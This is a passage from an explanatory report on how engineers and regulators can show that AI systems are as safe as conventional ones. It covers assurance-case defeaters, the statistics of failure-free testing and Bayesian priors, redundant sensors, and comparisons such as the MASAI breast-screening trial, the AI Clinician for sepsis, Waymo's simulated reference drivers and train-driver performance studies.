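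Correcting the number doesn't make the saw safer. The manufacturer could train the network on more gloves, or it could ban gloves and change the operational design domain. A ban would need its own claim that operators obey it, and an obvious defeater is that operators with cold hands will wear gloves anyway. Chen and colleagues explain that Assurance 2.0 requires the engineers to explicitly accept any remaining risk.

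A lazy author could answer the original defeater by writing that the workshops have heating. A reviewer could at least see from the record that nobody had checked, but couldn't use it to find objections that nobody had raised. Assurance 2.0 aims for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible new information would overturn the judgement. Engineers can work towards that but can't be certain they have reached it.

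### Whether the remedies find more flaws

No published study appears to show that stated defeaters, Hawkins's method or Assurance 2.0 helps reviewers find more real flaws than they would in an ordinary review. Gohar and Hunter tried their cards in two case studies and report that the cards exposed hidden assumptions and gaps in reasoning. This shows the method can be useful, but ordinary reviewers might have found the same problems.

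There is also little published material to study. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) is based on a search of two decades of papers, which often turned up partial assurance cases with no mention of defeaters. The researchers ended up with six safety arguments from ten papers, including their own work on small drones, and sorted the defeaters into seven broad categories. These categories may help engineers remember what to look for, but six arguments are too few to show which flaws are most common in industry.

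Language models could reduce the work of searching for defeaters, or objections to a safety case, which *CoDefeater* (2024) explores in two case studies. But a long list of objections isn't necessarily an improvement, since engineers also have to spend time on the mistaken ones. Chen and his colleagues, from the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve, chose Assurance 2.0 for their framework but count the practical handling of defeaters and confirmation bias among its limitations.

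A reasonably cheap experiment could answer part of the question. Researchers would plant known flaws in several safety cases, randomly assign reviewers to different review methods and give them equal time. They would then count the flaws each group found and its false alarms. Experienced reviewers would be hard to recruit, and planted flaws may be easier to spot than real ones. But even a small trial would give engineers better evidence than intuition.

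### The same question for conventional systems

In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway of NASA point out that people routinely accept conventional software because its developers followed a standard such as DO-178C or IEC 61508, although there is little compelling evidence that these standards work either. Most of their requirements concern development activities and relate only indirectly to safety. Relying on such a standard is therefore an experiment, and it is unplanned unless somebody collects the data needed to judge whether the standard works.

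The best reply is aviation's record of no modern accidents from failed verification. Bloomfield and Rushby note that engineers have achieved this mostly with basic methods such as code reviews and testing. Graydon and Holloway accept that the record is excellent but doubt that it proves the standards work. Developers' carefulness may explain both why their software is safe and why they follow the standard. Several participants in a workshop that Graydon and Holloway organised in 2014 thought the best teams would still build acceptably safe systems without any standard.

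That doubt is about why aircraft software has been safe, not whether it has been. The reason matters to anyone who wants to use the same process for a new kind of system, because the safety record may have depended on simple software or unusually careful teams.

Railways have the same difficulty. In *Insights from Railway Professionals*, Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2025) set out to test the common assumptions that automation can transfer from cars to trains, that railways are ready for it, and that the industry can measure safety properly. They interviewed eight people in Britain, recruited with the help of the train drivers' union.

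The participants welcomed technology that would help drivers read signals, but few wanted to remove the driver. They stressed that drivers must know about signals and level crossings kilometres before reaching them. Learning a first route typically takes 13 to 18 months. A camera that recognises signals would therefore replace only a small part of the driver's job.

Their answers about safety were less precise. Drivers described it as getting from A to B without hitting anyone, and route designers said that "Safety is when all of the rules are followed". To show that a new line was safe, the designers said they would follow the guidelines for earlier routes, which the industry updates after incidents. This is much the same kind of evidence as compliance with a software standard. A union safety officer said that closing a line for safety can push passengers into cars, which are more dangerous,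 and that people don't discuss this risk enough.

Eight people, all drivers or in closely related jobs, can't represent the whole industry. The railway does have some figures on driver error. Hunter and colleagues cite an estimate that drivers of passenger trains wrongly pass stop signals at a rate of one in 43,000. A camera that reads signals could be compared with that rate, but the rate doesn't cover the rest of a driver's work.

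To compare the two systems fairly, an assessor therefore has to ask the same question about both. An assessor who asks how often the saw's camera misses a hand should also ask how often the ordinary guard fails to protect one, and not accept the guard merely because it meets a standard. But the manufacturer can't use the weak evidence for both to claim that the camera is equally safe, because two unproven processes may produce very different numbers of injuries. The conventional system may also have years of accident records, which a new AI system lacks.

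## How much testing a claim of equal safety needs

The maker of a new AI system can build a record only by running it, in tests or early use, and counting failures. The rarer the failures have to be, the longer this takes.

### Running without a failure

Suppose the saw's guard has the same small probability *r* of failing dangerously in every hour of use, whatever happened in the hours before. The chance that it runs for *n* hours without failing is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*rn*). If a guard that only just missed its target would survive a test of this length 5% of the time, engineers whose guard survives can claim with 95% confidence that it meets the target. To show at confidence *C* that the failure rate is below *r*, they need a failure-free run of

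*n* ≥ −ln(1 − *C*)/*r*.

For 95% confidence, the run has to last about three times the average interval between failures at the target rate, because −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3.

Showing that a saw's guard has fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours therefore takes 3 million hours without one, for example from 1,500 saws that each run for 2,000 hours. If human drivers have one collision every 3.85 million kilometres, an automated car has to drive about 11.5 million kilometres without a collision. Deaths are much rarer, at 1.09 per 100 million miles on American roads in 2013. From that rate, the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they do no worse. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

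A system that is exactly as safe as the comparator has only a 5% chance of getting through such a test without a failure. To have an 80% chance of showing equal safety this way, a manufacturer needs a system that fails about one-thirteenth as often as the comparator.

### After a failure, or for a modest improvement

If the system fails during the test, the manufacturer can still make its claim, but only after a longer run. The table gives the exposure needed for 95% confidence.

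| Target rate | No failures | One failure | Two failures | Three failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saw guard: one dangerous failure per million hours | 3.0 million hours | 4.7 million | 6.3 million | 7.8 million |
| Car: one collision per 3.85 million km | 11.5 million km | 18.3 million | 24.2 million | 29.9 million |
| Car: 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 435 million | 578 million | 711 million |

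The manufacturer has to choose a column before testing starts. If it plans for 3 million hours and extends the test to 4.7 million after a failure, a guard exactly at the limit gets two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

A car that is only modestly safer than human drivers will have fatal accidents of its own, and the manufacturer then has to tell two similar rates apart. If the car's true rate is *λ* and the human rate is *H*, the distance is roughly

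*n* = *λ* × ((1.645 + 0.842)/(*H* − *λ*))².

The first number in the brackets corresponds to 95% confidence, and the second to an 80% chance that the manufacturer succeeds if the car is that good. For a car with 20% fewer deaths, Kalra and Paddock calculate that the test would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same hundred cars. For a 5% improvement, it would take 215 billion miles.

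A non-inferiority test only has to rule out that the car is worse than human drivers by more than a margin fixed in advance. With a margin of 20%, the same formula gives about 2.8 billion miles for a car that is 20% safer than human drivers, and about 14 billion for one that is exactly as safe. All these figures treat the death rate for human drivers as known and constant, although it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

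Testing a claim about injuries takes far fewer miles than testing one about deaths. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a car matches that rate, and 161 million miles would probably reveal a 20% improvement. This is why Waymo can already compare its injury crashes with human benchmarks. But inferring the death rate from the injury rate requires assuming that the ratio between them is the same for human and automated drivers. A car that avoids most minor collisions but occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian at high speed would have a different ratio.

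### What counts as a test

The formula also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Engineers call the mix of situations a system meets in real use its operational profile, and basing tests on that profile is established practice for conventional software. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, knew of only two recent studies that did this for machine learning.

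The tests should also be independent. Ten thousand hours of testing in one workshop with the same three operators provide less evidence than the same hours spread over a hundred workshops. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that doubts about independence eventually undermine confidence in a system even if it never fails a test. A very long run of successes may mean that the system is safe, or that the testers kept repeating the same easy situation.

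Somebody also has to recognise each failure and record what kind it was. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. In their invented log, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two false alarms and two missed dangers. If the log gave only the total of four errors, an assessor wouldn't know how many were missed dangers. The paper shows that even a deliberately cautious reading of such coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. False alarms are also hard to identify, because once the monitor has intervened, someone has to work out what would have happened if it hadn't.

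Imperfect labels in the test data raise similar doubts. Burton and Herd account for them with subjective logic, which divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to 1. After *p* passes and *f* failures, belief is *p*/(*p* + *f* + 2), disbelief is *f*/(*p* + *f* + 2), and the rest is uncertainty. In their example, a model passes 39,800 of 40,000 tests, or 99.5%, against a target of 98%. Once they allow for imperfect labels, the lower confidence bound falls below the target.

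For example, if trust in the labels is 99% (an invented figure), one way to apply it is to multiply belief and disbelief by 0.99 and add the amount removed to uncertainty. The estimated pass rate is belief plus half the uncertainty.

| | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Estimated pass rate | Lower 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels taken as correct | 0.99495 | 0.00500 | 0.00005 | 99.5% | 99.4% |
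| Labels trusted at 99% | 0.98500 | 0.00495 | 0.01005 | 99.0% | 97.6% |

The 40,000 tests now count for no more than about 200 tests with perfect labels. Running more tests with the same labellers would hardly help, but checking a sample of the labels might. The method is harsh because it treats the 1% as doubt about the labels as a whole. If exactly 1% of the labels were wrong, at most 400 passes would be hidden failures, and the model would still have passed at least 98.5% of its tests. Engineers therefore need to find out what is wrong with their labels before choosing how to discount them.

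### Starting from prior confidence

Engineers usually have some confidence in a system before they test it in use, and Bayesian inference lets them combine that confidence with the test results. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a prior probability for every possible failure rate, which hardly anyone can justify. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use a conservative version that requires much less. The engineers state only a probability *θ* that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious design goal *ε*. The calculation then uses the most pessimistic set of prior probabilities that fits this statement. If the test produces no failures, the required exposure is

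*n* ≥ ln[*C*(1 − *θ*)/((1 − *C*)*θ*)]/(*r* − *ε*).

Zhao and colleagues set *r* to the American death rate and *ε* to a rate a hundred times lower. With 90% prior confidence that its death rate is no higher than *ε*, the car needs 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million, but with only 10% prior confidence it needs 476 million. For the saw, 90% prior confidence that the guard fails ten times less often than required would reduce the test from 3 million hours to about 830,000.

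The saving depends on the 90%, which the safety case has to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest using simulations, verification of simple safety subsystems that don't use machine learning, and the record of similar systems that passed similar checks, though a new kind of neural network has few such predecessors. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), which Adelard wrote for Britain's defence laboratory, describes the same method and concludes that fairly high prior confidence could make the amount of testing feasible.

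By Zhao and colleagues' theorem, a single death in the same example raises the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The increase is so large because, after a death, the most pessimistic prior is one in which a car that meets the goal is almost perfect, with a death rate of 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, the lowest rate the example allows. Under that prior, a death is strong evidence that the car being tested doesn't meet the goal.

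### After a software update

Every calculation so far assumes a constant failure rate. Retraining a network may change its answers for any picture, so hours with the old version don't automatically count for the new one. If the saw's manufacturer updated the software every three months and restarted the count each time, it would need 6,000 saws to complete 3 million hours before the next update.

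Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of the evidence from an old version of a car still applies to a new one. If the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, which is enough for the claim in their example, the extra distance the new version must drive depends on how sure the engineers are that it is no worse.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
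|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

In the last row, the new version needs more miles than the old one did because the old version's assessment started from 90% confidence that it met the design goal, while the engineers assume only that the new version is probably no worse than the old. They could assess the new version from scratch, but they would then need a separate prior for it.

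*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies a related method to a car that stays the same but moves from winter to summer driving. In its example, the target is at most one failure in 1,000 traffic scenarios, and the assessors are 90% sure that summer is no worse than winter. A thousand winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones, and additional winter driving helps less and less. The paper leaves software updates for later work, but old evidence is probably worth no more after retraining than after a change of season.

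### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are much more common than accidents. Testers can estimate the accident rate from near misses using extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate floods higher than any on record.

Suppose that in 10,000 hours of use, the saw's blade stops with a hand less than 10 centimetres away 1,000 times, less than 8 centimetres away 100 times, and less than 6 centimetres away 10 times. Each 2-centimetre reduction in distance makes the event ten times rarer. If the pattern continues down to zero, a hand will touch the moving blade about once in a million hours. Without this extrapolation, the engineers would need millions of hours of use to estimate such a rate.

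The weak point is the assumption that the pattern continues. Beyond a high threshold, the theory usually approximates the share of events that are more extreme by at least *y* as

(1 + *ξy*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*),

where *σ* sets the scale and *ξ* determines how slowly extreme events become rarer. The regular pattern in the example corresponds to a *ξ* of almost zero. A curve with *ξ* = 0.1 can match the first two counts exactly and predict 15 stops under 6 centimetres, not far from the 10 in the data. But it also predicts 25 contacts in a million hours.

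Accidents may also have different causes from near misses. In every near miss in this example, the camera detected the hand but the blade stopped a little late. If the camera doesn't detect a brown glove, the blade doesn't stop at all. The estimate leaves out these accidents, because their frequency can't be calculated from the number of late stops.

### Deploying in steps

A manufacturer can also start with a small number of systems and add more as the evidence grows. Salako and Muhammad describe a formal version of this approach by Bishop and colleagues, called confidence bootstrapping. At each step, assessors use conservative Bayesian inference to calculate a lower bound on the chance of operating without a failure for a limited future period.

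Suppose the saw's guard is ten times worse than its target and fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours. If the manufacturer put 1,500 saws into use at once, it could expect about 30 dangerous failures in the first year. If it instead had 10 saws in use in the first year and 100 in the second, it could expect about two failures by the end of the second year, with an 89% chance of at least one. It could then stop selling the saws.

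However, stepwise deployment doesn't reduce the total evidence the manufacturer needs. If no guard failed during those two years, the record would rule out only rates above about 14 failures in a million hours. Stepwise deployment does expose fewer people while the evidence is weak, but this benefit depends on users reporting failures, the first workshops being similar to the later ones, and the manufacturer being willing to stop.

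### Redundant sensors

Redundancy can reduce the required testing the most. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) explains how BMW validated its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, for use in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The paper's numerical examples are simplified and don't come from the real car.

In one example, a car ahead swerves around a vehicle that has stopped between two lanes. The automated car meets this situation once every 50 hours. If it doesn't react, it always crashes, with a one in ten chance of the most serious grade of injury. To keep such injuries below 10⁻⁹ per hour, the car can fail to react at most once in 2 million encounters. Showing this by testing the whole car would take about 2 million encounters without a failure, which is impractical on a test track.

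BMW's engineers therefore use a camera, a radar and a laser sensor, and brake if at least two of them detect the obstacle. In a separate example with pedestrians, Werling and colleagues test each sensor in 1,000 encounters, in which the three sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. They estimate each failure probability as (failures + 1)/(tests + 2), which gives 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two fail together is about

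*p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ = 11/1,002² ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

Testing only the complete system would take about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate. Werling and colleagues conclude that the design and its assumptions reduce the data needed by a factor of 100.

The most important assumption is that the three sensors fail independently. The next table adds a shared cause, such as thick spray from a lorry, that blinds all three sensors at once. The last column compares the 1,000 encounters with the number that would give the same estimate for the complete system.

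| Shared cause blinds all sensors in | At least two sensors fail in about | Saving in test data |
|---|---|---|
| No encounters | 1 in 91,000 | 91-fold |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 84,000 | 84-fold |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 48,000 | 48-fold |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 9,000 | 9-fold |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 990 | None |

The 1,000 encounters can't show which row is correct. If the sensors never all failed together in those encounters, then by the formula at the start of this section we can rule out, at 95% confidence, only shared causes that occur in more than about 0.3% of encounters. Ruling out a shared cause that occurs in 1 in 100,000 encounters would take about 300,000 encounters, which is more testing than the voting was supposed to avoid.

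A condition such as heavy rain can also make sensors more likely to fail together without blinding them all. Suppose each of three sensors misses one pedestrian in 1,000 in dry weather and one in ten in heavy rain, and 1% of encounters happen in heavy rain. Each sensor then misses about one in 500 overall. If the failures were independent, the probability of at least two sensors missing the same pedestrian would be about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. But even if the sensors fail independently within each type of weather, the actual probability is about 2.8 × 10⁻⁴, or 24 times higher, because the misses cluster in the rain.

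To address this problem, Werling and colleagues train the neural networks for the three sensors on separate data and check the shared tools for errors. They also model conditions that affect several parts at once, such as rain that both shortens the detection distance and makes the road slippery. But they acknowledge that the dependence between very rare failures is hard to estimate. The hundredfold reduction in testing is therefore realistic only if engineers have good reasons, beyond the test results, to believe that the sensors rarely fail together.

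### The same limit for conventional software

The failure-free formula applies to any system, with or without machine learning. To show at 95% confidence that a conventional program fails less than once in a billion hours, as in the strictest railway target, testers would have to run it for 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on a single computer. Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, made this argument about conventional software in the early 1990s. Zhao and colleagues cite the same difficulty with what earlier researchers called "ultra-high reliability", and expect some targets to remain too high to verify in practice.

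A regulator who demands statistical proof of such a rate from an AI system is therefore asking for something that conventional software can't provide before it enters service either. The rate for the saw's guard is less demanding, so a manufacturer could test both kinds of system, and 3 million failure-free hours would support the same claim for each.

An AI system doesn't automatically warrant the same confidence as a conventional one at failure rates too low to test. Engineers can read a conventional program and trace each requirement to the code, which gives them reasons to trust it before testing starts. In Zhao and colleagues' method, such reasons determine *θ*, the prior confidence that a system meets its design goal. If careful review justified 90% prior confidence in a conventional system and only 10% in a neural network with the same design goal, the network would need about seven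 times as much failure-free testing to support the same claim.

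## Controlled comparisons of AI with conventional practice

Researchers can give an AI system and a conventional system the same task and compare the results. They don't need to know the conventional system's failure rate beforehand, which often nobody has measured. But the result applies only to the conventional system and conditions they chose.

### Non-inferiority

A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new system's failure rate exceeds the conventional system's by more than a margin, the largest increase that people are willing to accept. The trial uses a margin because chance always leaves some uncertainty, so no experiment can prove that two failure rates are exactly equal. Researchers calculate a confidence interval for the ratio of the new system's failure rate to the conventional system's. If the whole interval lies below the margin, they conclude that the new system is non-inferior.

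Suppose the saw's manufacturer tests the camera and the ordinary guard with dummy hands, in approaches so difficult that the guard fails about 5% of the time. The margin is 20%, so the ratio has to be below 1.2. If the camera fails *a* times and the guard *b* times in *n* approaches each, the 95% interval runs from about (*a*/*b*)/*k* to (*a*/*b*) × *k*, where

*k* = e^(1.96 × √(1/*a* + 1/*b* − 2/*n*)).

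| Approaches per device | Guard fails | Camera fails | Ratio | 95% interval | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 8 | 1.6 | 0.54 to 4.7 | Not shown |
| 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 1.0 | 0.68 to 1.47 | Not shown |
| 10,000 | 500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.89 to 1.13 | Yes |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 5,500 | 1.1 | 1.06 to 1.14 | Yes |

After the smallest trial, the manufacturer could truthfully report "no significant difference", even though the camera might fail almost five times as often as the guard. Small trials often fail to find a difference, so that result is not evidence of equal safety. In the largest trial, the camera is almost certainly worse than the guard, but it is still non-inferior because the difference is within the margin.

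Researchers have to set the margin before they see the results. Otherwise the manufacturer could look at the results of the 1,000-approach trial, choose a margin of 50% and declare success. The right margin depends on how serious the harm is. A 20% increase might be tolerable for scratches but not for lost fingers.

### The MASAI trial of breast screening

Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) is a Swedish randomised trial with a 20% non-inferiority margin. In standard screening, two radiologists read every woman's X-rays. In the AI group, a commercial program scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The program also helped radiologists detect suspicious areas. The trial therefore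 compared two ways of organising radiologists' work, and doesn't show how the program would perform without them.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening doesn't detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for women who joined between April 2021 and December 2022. The group sizes come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

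| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers of stage T2 or above (roughly, over 2 cm) | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom it cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

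The ratio of the interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI-supported reading was narrowly non-inferior. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. By the formula above, the upper limit would have passed 1.2 with two more cancers in the AI group, or with equal numbers in both groups. Even with more than 100,000 women, AI-supported reading needed a noticeably lower observed rate to be shown non-inferior.

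The trial's best single estimate is that AI-supported screening reduces interval cancers by 12%, but the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial therefore supports the claim that AI-supported screening isn't much worse on this measure, but doesn't establish whether it is better. AusDoc's headline and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* both present the 12% as an established reduction.

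The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger (p = 0.031), and the increase appeared across age groups and breast densities. In women with extremely dense breasts, sensitivity was 71.1% with AI and 60% without, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). But most of the overall increase comes from screening finding more cancers, about 340 with AI against 260 without, as calculated from the published percentages. Finding a cancer early helps a woman only if it would otherwise have harmed her, and some of these might never have caused symptoms. It is reassuring that sensitivity also rose for invasive cancers, but later screening rounds would give better evidence of whether finding the extra cancers helped.

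ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) also reports an earlier analysis, which found that the AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. This benefit is a good reason to accept a non-inferiority margin, since a hospital would otherwise have little reason to risk even a small loss of safety. A 20% increase in interval cancers would have meant about one more for every 2,800 women.

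### The AI Clinician for sepsis

Researchers can compare more cheaply by checking an AI's recommendations against decisions that people have already made. The AI Clinician is an experimental program that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis, a severe infection with organ failure. It learned from the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients in Boston, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. Its training rewarded treatment when the patient was still alive 90 days later.

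In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) used AMLAS to build the comparison into a safety argument. They defined four hazardous decisions with the help of clinical experts and counted how often the doctors had made them.

| Hazardous decision | Situations where it could occur | Doctors made it |
|---|---|---|
| Leave very low blood pressure almost untreated | 29,089 | 15,630 times (54%) |
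| Give the maximum vasopressor dose despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2,986 times (2.5%) |
| Give no fluid despite low pressure in both arteries and central veins | 661 | 356 times (54%) |
| Give the maximum fluid dose to a patient who probably has too much already | 9,409 | 3,517 times (37%) |

The AI Clinician recommended three of these significantly less often than doctors had chosen them. For withholding fluid, the difference was not significant, but that doesn't show that the AI and the doctors were equally safe. With only 661 situations, the AI could have made 35 more hazardous recommendations than the doctors and the difference would still not have been significant. Festor and colleagues had not set a non-inferiority margin.

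They then penalised hazardous decisions and retrained the program. Over the whole data set, doctors made 21,489 hazardous decisions. The original program recommended 20,079, and the retrained program recommended 18,929, which is 12% fewer than the doctors made. But these counts come from the training data, and the retrained program still needs the independent verification that AMLAS requires.

Also, some of these decisions were probably not mistakes. Experienced doctors left low blood pressure almost untreated more than half the time, which suggests that the definition of "hazardous" may be too broad. Festor and colleagues found that doctors did this more often with patients who were less ill, and acknowledge that the records probably include some dying patients and others with good reasons for unusual treatment. The doctors could also see things at the bedside that were not in the data.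 A program that scores better on the four definitions may therefore not be safer. No patient received the program's recommendations, so the study can't show what would have happened if they had.

More recent reviews suggest that this problem is still common. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* concludes that most evidence on AI for fluid treatment is retrospective. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a sepsis warning model that hospitals had widely adopted before independent researchers found that it detected only 33% of cases and that only 12% of its alarms were correct.

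The same review reports better results for another warning system, TREWS, which researchers followed through more than 590,000 patient encounters. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they didn't. However, researchers didn't randomize response times, and a busy ward may both respond slowly and give worse care in other ways.

### A simulated attentive driver

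Testing volunteers in potentially fatal crashes would be too dangerous, so Waymo compares its system with a simulated human driver. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues reconstructed fatal crashes from ten years in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo runs taxis. In 39 simulations, Waymo's software replaced a driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. In 20 of them, the software's normal driving kept an emergency from developing. In three, another vehicle hit Waymo's car from behind, which the software could not have prevented. The other 16 required emergency braking or swerving.

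The researchers also let NIEON, Waymo's model of an attentive driver, take over at that point. Waymo's software avoided 12 of the 16 collisions and NIEON avoided 10. Scanlon and colleagues estimate that the software removed 93% of the risk of serious injury and NIEON removed 84%. SAE International scheduled their paper for formal publication in April 2026.

The difference in collisions comes from two cases. If the two drivers were evenly matched, both cases would favour Waymo by chance a quarter of the time. The choice of crashes matters even more, because human driving had ended in a death in every one. The sample therefore can't show whether there are situations that people handle easily and the software doesn't.

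Waymo uses a much larger set of tests before it starts a driverless service. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes more than 13,000 simulated scenarios for San Francisco and Phoenix, divided into 35 groups. The software had to do at least as well as NIEON on both collisions and serious injuries in every group, and it did. Testing each group separately prevents good results with cars from hiding bad ones with cyclists.

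To check the scenario library's coverage, Kusano and colleagues reviewed 419 simulated collisions based on moments when a test driver had taken over on the road. A quarter of them (106) had no equivalent in the library, often because they involved a vehicle leaving a parking space or driveway in an unexpected way. Waymo added more scenarios, but driving in another city may well reveal others that are missing. The tests also leave out sensor failures, which Waymo examines separately.

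NIEON takes over at the speed and position of Waymo's car, so it doesn't choose how fast to approach a hazard. In one reconstructed crash, Waymo's software was driving at the speed limit and the original driver slightly below it. NIEON started at the higher speed and braked too late, and its risk of serious injury was slightly higher than in the real crash. Updates to Waymo's software can also change the comparator. When one new version braked earlier for pedestrians instead of passing close to them, NIEON's timing changed too.

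This became a practical issue on 23 January 2026, when a Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old girl who ran out from between stopped cars near a school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the taxi braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

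Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, objects in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that a careful driver would have adapted to the chaos of the school run or taken another route. A rough calculation supports him. If braking is constant, the distance that slows a car from 17 to 14 mph would slow it from about 11 to 6 mph, so a human with the model's reactions who had approached at 11 mph would have hit the girl no harder than the taxi did. The taxi was within the 25 mph limit. The US accident investigators' preliminary report, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), doesn't yet give a probable cause.

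In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a successor to NIEON called ReD (Reference Driver), which it says can also anticipate risks and avoid getting into a conflict. The underlying research, by Waymo and Delft University of Technology, treats driving as an attempt to avoid surprises. The simulated driver predicts what other vehicles might do, accumulates evidence that its current plan is failing, and makes a new plan once that evidence passes a threshold.

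In *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) compared their active inference model with human data in three situations: a car ahead brakes suddenly, an oncoming car crosses into the lane, and a car fails to yield at a junction. They adjusted the model by hand to fit the first two and kept the same settings for the third. The model reproduced many human results, including crashes. When an oncoming car steered straight at them, most people in a driving simulator crashed, and the model crashed in 82% of runs. But when the car came only partly into the lane, the model typically steered at least half a second later than people.

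A model can copy human driving accurately without establishing how well people should drive. When Schumann and colleagues had the model evaluate ten times as many plans, its crash rate in the head-on case fell from 82% to 52%. Anyone who uses the model to represent a "careful and competent" driver therefore has to decide which version counts as competent. All three situations also begin with another vehicle's sudden move, so they don't test whether the model would slow down outside a school. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders can at least investigate.

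Work outside Waymo has the same difficulty. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) uses simulations to estimate how often a skilled, attentive driver could not avoid a collision, and leaves it to future research to determine whether its driver model is appropriate.

### Measuring train drivers

Railway researchers have begun to measure how well real drivers perform. Tagiew and Balaji (2025) argue in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* that a human driver can serve as the reference system for a driverless train under the EU procedure. They report a consensus that ordinary colour cameras are similar enough to eyes for this comparison. Developers of a system that uses other kinds of sensor would need a different reference system or another method of approval.

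The data come from 43 qualified drivers in two simulators. Orange or brown cubes, 90 or 180 centimetres wide, appeared on or beside straight track about 800 metres ahead, and drivers sounded the horn as soon as they saw one. The researchers varied the speed (40 to 160 km/h), the contrast and the train protection system, and recorded 711 reaction times and distances.

These measurements could become targets for an automatic system, but the published data don't include how many cubes the drivers missed, which may matter more than how quickly they reacted to the others. The drivers also knew that cubes would appear, at a rate of several per half-hour, whereas a real driver may go months without seeing an obstacle. The results therefore probably make drivers look more alert than they are in service, so a system held to them would have to meet a stricter standard than the existing railway does.

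Tagiew and Balaji cite an analysis of accident records from an unnamed European region in which drivers could avoid about 28% of collisions in good visibility, but only 12% in all conditions.

Trains take so long to stop that seeing an obstacle often isn't enough. Tagiew (2023), in *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric*, gives the example of a train at 130 km/h that brakes at 1 metre per second squared and needs 652 metres to stop. In field experiments, drivers typically spotted a car on the track at 300 metres by day and at less than 60 metres by night. If the horn and brakes start together at distance *d*, and the people in the car can hear the horn from there, they have

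*t* = (*v* − √(*v*² − 2*ad*))/*a*

seconds to get out, where *v* is the train's speed and *a* its braking rate. That is 9.6 seconds at 300 metres but only 1.7 seconds at 60 metres. An automatic system that sees further at night could save lives even if it can't prevent the collision.

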